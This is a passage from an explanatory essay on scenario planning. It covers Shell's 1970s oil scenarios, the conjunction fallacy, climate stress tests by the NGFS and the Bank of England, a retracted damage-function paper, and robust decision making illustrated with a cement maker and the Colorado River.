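In September 1972, the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed an oil supply disruption in 1975, when the producers and the companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. Either private enterprise or government intervention would solve the resulting problem, or nobody would and an energy crisis would follow. Harvard Business Review (2013) summarises scenarios that Shell issued in January 1973, including two much like these. In "Crisis Scenario", the world responds late to a coming energy gap, prices spiral upward and producer governments nationalise the industry. In "Dirigiste Solution", consumer governments step in with subsidies, restrictions and conservation, and the public supports them.

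Most of Shell's managers expected to go on drilling wells, building refineries and ordering tankers, so Wack doubted they would listen. The B family of scenarios was meant to challenge them. It assumed there would somehow be enough oil and spelled out what would have to be true for that to happen. One scenario depended on ten years of low growth, which looked unlikely as the economy recovered and which governments would try hard to avoid. Another assumed the world would muddle through because everyone behaved well, which the planners could not justify rationally.

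Wack's team called the third the "three-miracles" scenario. It needed a miracle in exploration, with 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in every province. With just three provinces and independent chances, the probability would be below 3%. The scenario also needed a political miracle, since producers would have to drain their reserves to suit consumers and leave the money in the bank to lose value through inflation. Finally, with no spare capacity left, it needed years without a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand.

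Challenge scenarios are useful for any company whose managers already believe in a comfortable future. If the planners had only told the managers that business as usual was unlikely, the managers could have disagreed. Once the managers saw the conditions it required written down, they had to say which of those unlikely conditions they expected to be met.

The planners also quantified both families by volume, price and effect on each producer and consumer. Top management then decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies. These companies tested their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios, with the muddling-through scenario as a check. A few months later, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios, while the rest only found them interesting. Wack also thought that six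 scenarios were far too many and that they needed proper names.

In 1973 the planners dropped the B family and made the disruption their new surprise-free scenario. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They did not claim to know when the price would rise, or how far. Many managers were still keen to expand during the boom, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. One delayed the disruption by 5 years, roughly the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service, and the other by 15 years, roughly the time it took to pay one off. They used the phantoms to measure regret, meaning how much Shell would lose by preparing for a disruption that came late.

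Phantoms let planners take an objection seriously even if they think it unlikely. A manager who thought the planners were alarmists could see what would happen if the company followed them and they were wrong. But both of Shell's phantoms moved the disruption later, and it came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than the 1975 date in the 1972 scenarios. Shell did run three simulations in which the oil shock came before, during and after an economic downturn, which led it to prepare for a worse slump. But Wack describes no phantom that measured the consequences of a disruption arriving halfway through the preparations. The invented AI developer would need one, because its main worry is that its safeguards will come too late.

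### Did the scenarios make Shell successful?

The editors' introduction to Wack's article credits scenario planning with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 crisis, though not for its timing, and with the company's decision to sell its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while others were stockpiling. Wack makes a more limited claim for 1973. He says the scenarios showed their full worth only after the embargo began, when managers from Finland to New Zealand shared a picture of events and could each adapt locally.

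It is hard to believe the scenarios had a large effect when no more than a third of Shell's decision centres were acting on the 1972 set, though the 1973 set and the crisis itself may have persuaded more. Shell was also already more decentralised than the other big oil companies, and it decentralised further, which by Wack's account helped it adjust faster. We can't observe how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack also had strong reasons to remember them as important, but his article is more believable because it is unusually frank about what failed.

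Later evidence is mixed. The magazine strategy+business notes that scenarios did not spare Shell some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, or the damage from its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar storage facility in the North Sea. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had far deeper impact, and that senior leaders had more ownership of them. Shell also had to train people and redesign its planning system. A 2001 field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and earned more. However, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) notes that the study's design cannot rule out that stronger companies are more likely to take up scenario planning.

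In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), Jenny Andersson, a historian who worked in the scenario archives at Oxford, argues that Shell used its scenarios to answer its critics as well as to plan. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was claiming that oil was a limited resource and that its price should reflect this. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* then brought a similar idea to the Western public in 1972. Shell could tell stories of innovation and new markets in which limits mattered less and international oil companies still played a leading role.

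Shell's planners had started with scenarios in 1967, at the Hudson Institute in the United States, under the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Their own scenarios included a "Belle Epoque" of growth led by multinational companies and a "world of internal contradictions" in which governments took control and the oil majors declined. An oil company would presumably prefer the first. Andersson also finds that Shell presented the early scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC. Wack mentions the presentations to governments too, but describes them as a warning of the coming disruption.

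The case for a persuasive purpose gets stronger with time. In a 1979 planning document on large industrial projects, Shell's planners listed society's reactions among the constraints on management. Related scenario work recommended involving local people early, partly to calm their protests. By contrast, the archives hold almost nothing from before the late 1980s about the climatic effects of burning fossil fuels. They also lack a confidential 1988 report in which Shell's planners proposed using scenarios to study those effects. According to Andersson, the archives neither show nor rule out that Shell tried to dismiss early warnings of climate change.

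Andersson's history and Wack's are compatible for the years up to 1973. A careful study of what Iran would want is as useful to a refinery manager as to an executive who wants a minister to worry about OPEC. The difference between planning and persuasion matters more for a published scenario, whose readers may be the people it is meant to win over.

### What stories do to judgement

A well-told story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during the next year. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every future with both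 events is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

When writers add steps to explain how a scenario unfolds, the story reads better but becomes less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. In the three-miracles scenario, the planners instead separated the conditions so that managers could see how many had to hold at once.

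Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggests that planners can make use of the mistake. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and a believable story about a different future may make them less sure. Schoemaker ran two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges, the high and low figures they put around a forecast, and two on whether their beliefs were consistent. The subjects were MBA students who forecast things like profit margins and market shares for strategic issues of their choice. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure of their forecasts.

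Three years later, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. Their psychology undergraduates forecast social trends five decades ahead, such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may conflict because Schoemaker's experiment had no control group and the MBA students knew more about their subject. A third student experiment, from 2013, found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Its subjects also rated their own decisions as better, though that is weak evidence that they were.

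Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts on real decisions in workshops at American transport agencies, where executives, government planners and others judged investments such as highways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert read one scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and judged the investments as if that scenario had come true. Afterwards, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared results. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before the workshop, after their single scenario and at the end.

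Using several scenarios did not make workshop participants more or less confident overall. In a workshop at an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4%. The result was similar at a state transport department, where 189 of 343 judgements changed with no significant shift in confidence.

A single scenario pushed experts' judgements in the direction of its story. At the port, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that did well in the expert's scenario became more favourable, against 47% of all changed judgements. For investments that did badly, 69% became less favourable, against 53%. Experts who had been most certain beforehand changed the smallest share of their judgements, about 36% in both workshops, compared with 56% and 71% overall. These experts may have needed the scenarios most,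 although the researchers note that an expert's prior view might already have matched the scenario.

In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside funds (the most flexible). They chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. Though modest, this shift is the result closest to what a resilience test should achieve, because a flexible plan is easier to change when the future turns out differently than expected.

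The workshops had no control group, because the agencies were using the results for their own planning. Some opinions might have changed after any full day of discussion with colleagues. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas Shell used scenarios year after year.

Longer studies are mostly single cases. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center by an author with over three decades inside the agency. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre was an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios, partly because many thought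 commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and wrote their own around NASA's traditional role. Yet the integrator idea came up during and after the retreat, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. Companies were building spacecraft by then, so NASA might have gone the same way without the scenarios.

### The reader who was not in the room

The people whose judgement changed in these studies did much more than read scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues' experts spent a day arguing about the scenarios and voting on investments, and the researchers did not test whether reading alone would have had the same effect. Wack came to think that planners had to link a scenario to each manager's deepest concerns, and that some later Shell scenarios went unused because they lacked this link. Investors and regulators have different concerns from managers,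 and usually get only a page or two to read.

Lendlease, a property company that the TCFD uses as an example, wrote four climate scenarios of its own, made a video for each, and took more than 200 senior leaders through one-day workshops. Lendlease says the workshops led to immediate actions and helped it set new targets. It also put the written scenarios on its website, but members of the public who read them, unlike the workshop participants, cannot ask the head of a business unit which of its projects would fail.

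Outsiders also have less protection against a good story. A manager who finds a scenario too convenient can ask the people who wrote it what they left out. Readers of an annual report see only the scenarios that the company chose to publish, in its own words, and because of the conjunction fallacy they may judge a smooth account more likely than it is. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios or used them in their strategy. They add that companies may learn less when outside consultants do the work. A company that relies on consultants could publish a polished narrative that had not changed the thinking of anyone who works there.

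A preparer can give outsiders some of what managers get from the workshop. It can state the focal question and the decision that the scenarios changed, or say that they changed none. It can list the predetermined elements with the evidence for them, which readers can check because the events have already happened. For any scenario in which its plan does well, it can list the conditions that have to hold, as Shell's planners did with their miracles. Readers can then count the conditions and look for the least plausible one, even if they may not be able to put a probability on the whole story.

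## Putting numbers on a scenario

Once a company has a story that challenges its plan, outsiders will want to know how much money is at stake. The TCFD advises companies to state the direction of an effect first, then estimate its rough size, and build a model last.

A carbon price could send customers to the cement maker if its competitors run older and dirtier kilns, though its managers might assume the price could only hurt them. The team needs to settle the direction of the effect before calculating its size, because a spreadsheet will produce an exact figure from either assumption.

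To estimate the rough size of an effect, the Climate Financial Risk Forum (2020), a group of UK financial firms convened by regulators, suggests starting with simple "what if" questions, such as what a carbon price of $100 a tonne would do. The cement maker emits 2 million tonnes a year, so it would owe $200 million, more than its annual earnings of $150 million. This calculation is enough to show that the carbon price is worth modelling, whereas a flood that costs $3 million probably isn't, at least on the first attempt.

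A model adds timing and knock-on effects. The rough estimate is still useful for checking the model's result. If the rough estimate is $200 million and the model gives $2 million, someone has probably made an error.

### Story and simulation

When writers finish a story and hand it to modellers, the numbers may end up illustrating a story that doesn't add up. Joseph Alcamo, in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments*, a 2001 report for the European Environment Agency, proposed a method called "story and simulation", in which the two groups correct each other:

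1. The organisers set up a scenario team to run the project and a scenario panel to supply the ideas.
2. The team proposes goals and an outline. The panel revises them and drafts the storylines.
3. The team turns the storylines into figures for the driving forces, such as population and economic growth.
4. Modellers use those figures to calculate the outcomes.
5. The panel looks at the results and revises the storylines.
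6. Everyone repeats steps 3 to 5 until the words and numbers are acceptable.
7. Outsiders review the draft, and the team and panel revise it and publish.

Alcamo's sample timetable for an international project takes three years. *The SAS Approach* (Alcamo, 2008) describes two projects that worked roughly like this. One was the World Water Vision, which looked at the world's fresh water in 2025. Alcamo sat on its panel of 17. Some members wanted stories, which the public would understand, while others wanted numbers, which engineers would expect. The panel used both and went through the cycle twice. The modellers could check, for example, whether a storyline's population and economic growth were consistent with its water use.

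The IPCC put numbers first in its emissions scenarios of 2000 because it needed figures for climate models. The storylines mainly explained why the modellers had chosen their inputs. In one storyline, the world economy grows by about 3% a year to 2100, while the energy needed for each dollar of output falls by 1.3% a year. Together, those rates increase energy use about fivefold over a century. A writer who described that world only as rich and efficient might have missed the increase.

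Climate researchers later started from words again for the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies might develop this century. The accounts differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a changed climate. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) presents them as narratives for large world regions that modellers could use as a basis for scenarios of emissions and land use. Modellers working on one of the models, MESSAGE-GLOBIOM, turned three of the five into numbers, according to *SSP narratives*, part of its documentation. SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway, now has a world population of 9.5 billion in 2050. Its world economy grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion by 2050 and $641 trillion by the end of the century.

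The method's weak point is the conversion in step 3. The World Water Vision team used its best judgement to turn words into inputs, and another team could reasonably have chosen different figures for the same sentence. Alcamo lists this conversion and the difficulty of reproducing the results as the method's two drawbacks. The research institute SEI adds that the method seems to suit projects that already have a model, which most companies don't have.

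But a company can copy the cycle with a spreadsheet. In the cement maker's disorderly story, banks refuse to lend against old kilns, and the company says in its resilience statement that it would recover in four years, the time it takes to replace them. Suppose new kilns cost $400 million. The finance team would point out that a company losing $30 million a year cannot pay for them without a loan, so it would not recover in four years. The managers would find this problem only by using the story and the spreadsheet together, and would then have to change the plan, perhaps by starting the replacement before year 8 or arranging credit in advance.

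### From a carbon price to the accounts

The cement maker needs several assumptions of its own to turn a story into a figure in its accounts. The table follows the sudden $90 carbon price through to an impairment, the write-down a company records when an asset is worth less than the value on its books. The kilns have 15 years left and a book value of $700 million. For simplicity, the company treats its earnings as cash and ignores tax.

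| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in year 8 | $90 a tonne | Judgement, from the story |
| Emissions | 2 million tonnes a year | The company's own measurements |
| Carbon bill | $180 million a year | Multiplication |
| Share passed on to customers | Half, or $90 million | Judgement |
| Earnings after the bill | $60 million a year | 150 − 180 + 90 |
| Value of the kilns | About $514 million | 15 years of earnings, discounted at 8% a year |
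| Impairment | About $186 million | 700 − 514 |

The company does not record the scenario's impairment in this year's accounts, because the assumed price may never occur. It can publish the figure alongside the accounts and name the line the impairment would affect.

The impairment depends heavily on how much of the cost the company passes on to customers. It is about $32 million if the company passes on 60% and about $340 million if it passes on 40%. Nobody at the company can know that share to within ten percentage points for a price that starts eight years from now, so reporting only "$186 million" implies far more certainty than the people who calculated it could have.

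A bank that lent money against the cement maker's kilns also has to expect larger losses on the loan, because the borrower is now weaker and the security is worth less.

### One set of numbers for many firms

If every bank chose its own carbon price, a supervisor could not add up the results, so the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) publishes common scenarios. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth set, which has seven scenarios that differ in how strict climate policy is and when it starts. Three models of the energy system, land use and the economy calculate a low-cost or otherwise optimal way to meet each scenario's targets. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures, and a macroeconomic model estimates the effects on the economy.

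Like the cement maker, the modellers sometimes had to turn a phrase into a number. To represent a drop in business confidence when policy suddenly changes in the two disorderly scenarios, they raised the investment premium, the extra return that investors demand, by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032. That is a reasonable guess, but a panic might be three times as bad or last five years.

All seven scenarios also use SSP2 for population and economic growth. A firm that ran all of them without changing these inputs would not consider a world that stays poor, or one in which countries turn inward and stop trading.

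The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) show what happens when a supervisor gives common scenarios to real firms. Seven banks and building societies and the largest insurers took part. The Bank adapted three NGFS scenarios, each lasting 30 years:

- Early Action, in which the carbon price rises gradually from about $30 a tonne at the end of 2020 to just under $900 in 2050.
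- Late Action, in which the price stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to over $1,000 by 2050. Unemployment in the UK reaches 8.5% during a short recession.
- No Additional Action, in which governments do nothing more and warming reaches 3.3°C. The Bank moved conditions that would arise only later in the century into the 30 years, so that firms would have to deal with them.

The firms estimated their losses as if their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020. This made the results easier to interpret but probably made the losses larger, since a bank would have three decades to stop lending to the worst-hit companies. On the other hand, the exercise covered only banks' losses on lending, not on trading.

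In Late Action, climate risks more than doubled the banks' loan losses, adding about £110 billion. Financial Reporter's *Climate delay could cost banks an extra £110bn, BoE stress tests show* puts the total at around £225 billion. Losses from climate risks were 30% higher than in Early Action, and about 40% of them came in the first five years of the transition. In both transition scenarios, banks expected to write off an average of 35% of their lending to the worst-hit sectors, including mining, manufacturing and transport. Green Alliance's *Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022), a campaign group's briefing, gives combined losses of £334 billion for banks and insurers in No Additional Action. Across the scenarios, the losses were roughly 10–15% of annual profits. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of the transition, and it did not use the results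 to set capital requirements.

The most instructive result for a reader of disclosures is how much the firms disagreed, even though they all had the same scenarios. When several firms estimated losses on the same corporate customers, the most cautious estimates were on average about ten times the least cautious. The Bank's own staff thought that insurance losses in the UK could rise by up to four times as much as insurers had projected. An investor reading a single bank's report would have seen one figure and had no reason to doubt it, whereas the Bank could compare every firm's answers.

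A company that borrows a carbon price from these scenarios also needs to know what the price means. Ju and colleagues explain that the NGFS's carbon prices are shadow prices, which represent the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet the scenario's target. They are not forecasts of a tax or a market price. The Bank similarly describes its price as a summary of many policies. If the cement maker multiplied $900 by its 2 million tonnes, it would get a bill of $1.8 billion, twelve times its earnings. However, a government might reach the same target by banning old kilns. The company would then pay no carbon tax but would have to spend $400 million on new kilns, which would appear in a different part of the accounts. Landry, Carranza and colleagues (2019), in *Climate-Related Financial Disclosures*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, add that models formulate carbon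 prices in different ways, so two companies can both write "$100 a tonne" and mean different things.

### A damage function and a retracted paper

Carbon prices represent the risks of the transition. For physical risks, modellers use a damage function, which converts a change in the climate into a loss of economic output. A simple one might set the loss at 1% of GDP times the square of the warming in degrees, which gives 4% at 2°C and 9% at 3°C.

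Many damage functions come from past data on weather and growth, and the results depend on how long the damage lasts. Suppose every year is hot enough to take 1% off output. If the economy recovers fully each time, output stays 1% below where it would have been. If each loss is permanent, the losses build up to 22% after 25 years. Ju and colleagues call the persistence of losses an unresolved question.

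In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a new damage function in *Nature*. They allowed losses to persist for a limited time, and they included changes in rainfall and temperature variability as well as average warming. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) gives their main estimate as $38 trillion a year by 2049. In July 2024, the journal corrected some rows of data that it had printed as decimals instead of percentage points, a hundredfold error of the kind a rough calculation can catch.

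The NGFS adopted the function that November. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* reports that the NGFS's estimated losses tripled, to 15% of world GDP by 2050 and 30% by 2100.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. One showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the economic data contained errors. *Too Big to Fail* (Pielke, 2025), a critic's account of the affair, reports that correcting those data cut the projected damage in 2100 by about two-thirds and left the estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the same cut applied to the NGFS's figures, they would return to roughly their level before the new function.

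The second critique was that Kotz and colleagues' uncertainty estimates did not allow for correlation between neighbouring regions. Such regions share heatwaves and recessions, so ten of them provide less information than ten regions scattered around the world. If 100 regions move together in 10 blocs, the analyst has closer to 10 independent observations than 100, and the true margin of error is about three times what a calculation treating all 100 as independent would give.

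The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They broadly agreed with the criticisms and had already posted a revised version, which *Nature* considered too different to publish as a correction. In a statement from PIK (2025), they defended their qualitative conclusions, including that climate change does substantial damage to the economy and that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious action. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* likewise argues that the threat remains even if the true figure is disputed. These conclusions may be enough for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, but they are less help to a bank that used the paper's number to publish a loss in pounds.

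In August, the NGFS had posted a notice on the page for its fifth set of scenarios, NGFS (2024), warning users that the authors had revised their analysis, "with limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account and listed the outputs it did not affect, but did not withdraw the scenarios. It also promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said that a new independent scientific committee would advise on them. PIK is one of the research institutes that build the scenarios, so outside advice seems sensible. In late October 2026, the latest items on the NGFS publications list did not include new long-term scenarios.

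Part of the problem is false precision, which a company can help readers notice by publishing a range instead of a single figure, naming the assumption that changes the result most, and saying how far the result moves. For the cement maker, that means giving the impairment as $32–340 million and explaining that it depends on what customers will pay. If a loss estimate comes from someone else's damage function, the company can repeat the calculation with a second function, because a range from one method isn't enough. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on damage functions, gives losses of 44–88% at 3°C as an example of the ranges it recommends that the NGFS report. The NGFS's own figure of 30% is below that range.

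### What the models leave out

A range shows how much the result varies with the inputs, but it can't show the effect of anything the model leaves out. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), UK actuaries argued that the climate models commonly used in finance implied mild losses at high levels of warming because they omitted tipping points.

Past data come from a world that has warmed by a little over 1°C, so a smooth curve fitted to them will stay smooth at 3°C, even if an ice sheet would by then be collapsing. The NGFS's figures are still mild in one sense after the tripling, because a world economy 30% smaller in 2100 than the $641 trillion in SSP2 would be about four times its 2015 size. Carbon Tracker similarly complains that the estimates assume strong growth will continue despite high warming.

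According to the magazine IPE, the NGFS acknowledged when it presented its fourth set of scenarios in 2023 that they did not represent tipping points, and it asked users to be fully aware of the models' limits. Its general defence is that the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and that users remain responsible for managing their own risks. Nobody has data on how an economy copes with a collapsing ice sheet, so any estimate of the cost would be a guess, but a model that omits the collapse puts its cost at zero, which is probably a worse guess. Few companies that use the scenarios could estimate the cost themselves, so leaving them responsible for it does not get it into the numbers.

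Some omissions make losses look too large. The damage functions don't allow for future adaptation, such as new sea walls or crops. Other omissions matter to particular firms. For river floods, the NGFS's modellers count damage to assets and assume that flood defences never improve. Their estimates leave out the weeks when the cement maker couldn't dig in its riverside quarry.

A preparer can make omissions visible by going through the narrative and checking whether each event has a number. For the cement maker's disorderly scenario, the list might look like this:

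| Event in the story | In the calculation? | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Governments set a price of $90 in year 8 | Yes | None |
| Banks stop lending against old kilns | No | Losses look too small |
| Builders switch from cement to timber | No | Losses look too small |
| The company replaces a kiln early | No | Losses look too large |

The company doesn't need a figure for every row. Investors can see from the list that two of the three events missing from the calculation would make things worse, and they can ask about the credit lines. If the company published only the calculation, investors wouldn't know that its managers had thought of a lending freeze.

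### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose ten banks each face a true loss of £1 billion. If each uses its own model and the errors are unrelated, some will estimate too high and others too low, and their estimates will probably add up to about £10 billion. If all ten use one model that halves the losses, the estimates add up to £5 billion and no bank stands out. An investor who compares the reports may take their agreement as confirmation that the estimates are right.

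Common scenarios therefore have a drawback as well as a benefit. The tenfold disagreement in the Bank of England's exercise makes banks harder to compare, but the Bank learned from it how uncertain the estimates were. If a supervisor removed the disagreement by imposing a single method, errors in that method would be harder to notice.

The retracted paper apparently did less harm than it could have. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, a consultancy's review, lists supervisors that have used NGFS scenarios in their stress tests. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second set, Singapore's supervisor the third, and those of Hong Kong and Japan the fourth. None of those exercises contained the new damage function, which the NGFS introduced in the fifth set. Banks and companies that took their own figures from the fifth set may have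 used it. It affects that set's estimates of GDP lost to gradual warming. The estimates for extreme weather, which the NGFS carried over from the fourth set, are unaffected, as are almost all outputs that cover only transition risks.

A reader can tell whether a report has this problem only if the company names the scenario set, its version, the model and the outputs it used. "We used NGFS scenarios" is too vague, but "we used carbon prices from the fifth set, Delayed Transition, and no damage estimates" is specific enough. If a source turns out to be wrong, the company should also say whether it has recalculated its results.

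Many firms can't give those details because they buy their figures from a supplier. The Bank of England found that participants had relied heavily on outside data and projections, and told them to examine these more closely. The Climate Financial Risk Forum suggests asking suppliers how transparent their inputs and assumptions are, what customers won't be able to see, and whether customers can change the assumptions. If a supplier refuses to answer, the company can still tell its investors so and name the supplier. Investors who own shares in several of that supplier's customers could then see that those companies' estimates come from the same source.

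## Testing a plan without agreed probabilities

An investor who reads that a sudden carbon price would cut the value of the cement maker's kilns by $186 million will probably ask how likely that price is. Climate researchers argued over a similar question in 2001. The IPCC had recently published 40 emissions scenarios for this century, calling them "neither predictions nor forecasts" and declining to assign a probability to any of them.

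### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the worry behind this argument, which is that users will pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume all are equally likely if experts supply no probabilities.

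Within three months, two other climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, had made that assumption in print. They treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and got a range of 1.7–4.9°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. A team led by John Reilly used different methods and got 1.1–4.5°C.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how someone divided the future into scenarios. If the cement maker has one orderly and one disorderly scenario, equal weights give the disorderly one a 50% chance. If its planners add a second orderly scenario with a slightly different starting price, that chance drops to a third, although nothing in the world has changed. So Schneider was right about what users do, but whether experts would do any better is a separate question.

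Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They and others held that nobody can determine objective probabilities for social and economic trends far into the future. The IPCC's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass their review process.

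This argument rests partly on Knight's point that a unique situation has no past cases to count. But many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. Without past cases, such a probability isn't objective, so others have good reason to reject it, but it still has meaning.

The other part of the argument, that the odds depend on what people decide, is stronger for governments than for companies. The cement maker doesn't set the carbon price, so its managers can reasonably estimate the odds of a given price, as they would for any other uncertain event.

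In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith also argued that scenarios built as a few detailed storylines make people overconfident, partly through the conjunction effect and partly because a detailed story makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. The transport workshops only partly support this, since the experts were about as confident after several scenarios as before.

A company can also test a plan without probabilities. In an essay on climate assessment, Morgan suggests asking how "bounding analysis" can narrow the range of possible answers when prediction is out of reach, and which strategies are likely to be robust anyway. The cement maker can roughly bound its losses without a detailed model. However high the carbon price goes, the company need not lose much more than the $150 million a year it earns now, because it could close the kilns.

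### Running the plan through many futures

Robust decision making is a way of testing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. It grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined because they thought their models gave "insight" instead of predictions, and the sceptics questioned the value of insight from such a model. RAND's researchers eventually settled on running a model many times under different assumptions to see when a decision turns out badly. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

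The analysts work in a loop:

1. They agree with the people affected on the plan's goals, the available actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it works. This search is called scenario discovery.
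4. They describe those conditions in words and compare how other plans do under them.
5. They revise the plan, add futures that might break the new version, and run everything again.

The cement maker can do a small version by hand. It earns $150 million a year before carbon costs and emits 2 million tonnes. Suppose it is unsure of the carbon price, P dollars a tonne, and the share of the cost it can pass on to customers, s. Its yearly earnings in millions of dollars are then 150 − 2P(1 − s). The team tries prices of $30, $60, $90, $120 and $150 with shares of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, which makes 20 futures, and counts a loss as a failure. The plan to keep the old kilns fails in five of them.

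Next, the team looks for a short description of the five failures. "A price of $90 or more, with customers paying a quarter or less" covers six futures, and the plan fails in five of them. "A price of $120 or more, with customers paying a quarter or less" covers four futures, and the plan fails in all of them, but it misses one failure. Coverage is the share of all failures that a description captures, and density is the share of the futures inside it that are failures. The first description has 100% coverage and 83% density, while the second has 80% coverage and 100% density. Real studies may have dozens of uncertain factors, so analysts leave the search to an algorithm, which might start with every future and keep trimming off the edges where failures are rare.

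The team now has to explain why the carbon price would be high while customers refuse to pay more. Perhaps the government taxes its own cement makers but not imports, and builders buy abroad. That would make a good narrative scenario. Nobody could complain, as Shell's managers did in 1971, that it has no bearing on a decision, because the team found it by looking for the conditions in which the plan fails. The team can then test changes to the plan against the same 20 futures. If replacing the oldest kilns cut emissions to 1.5 million tonnes, the company would make a loss in three of them instead of five, before counting the cost of the new kilns.

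A company should report such counts carefully. Five failures in 20 futures do not mean a 25% chance of failure. If the team had also tried prices of $10 and $20, it would have had five failures in 28 futures, but the company would have been no safer. A reader who sees "our strategy succeeds in 82% of the futures we tested" should therefore ask who chose the futures. The description of the failures is much more useful, since it stays roughly the same when the team adds easy cases.

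### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres in the United States. In 2010 the seven states that share it and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of whether the river could meet their needs up to 2060. Past records alone were a poor guide because the climate was warming and demand was rising.

The analysts combined nearly 2,000 sequences of river flow with six scenarios of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. The sequences came from historical records, older evidence of past climates, and climate models. One test was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

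Scenario discovery summarized the thousands of runs as a single condition. Under current management, the states on the lower river were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The study named this condition Low Historical Supply because the record already contained examples of it. The name was well chosen because managers who distrusted climate models could not dismiss the danger as purely a product of those models.

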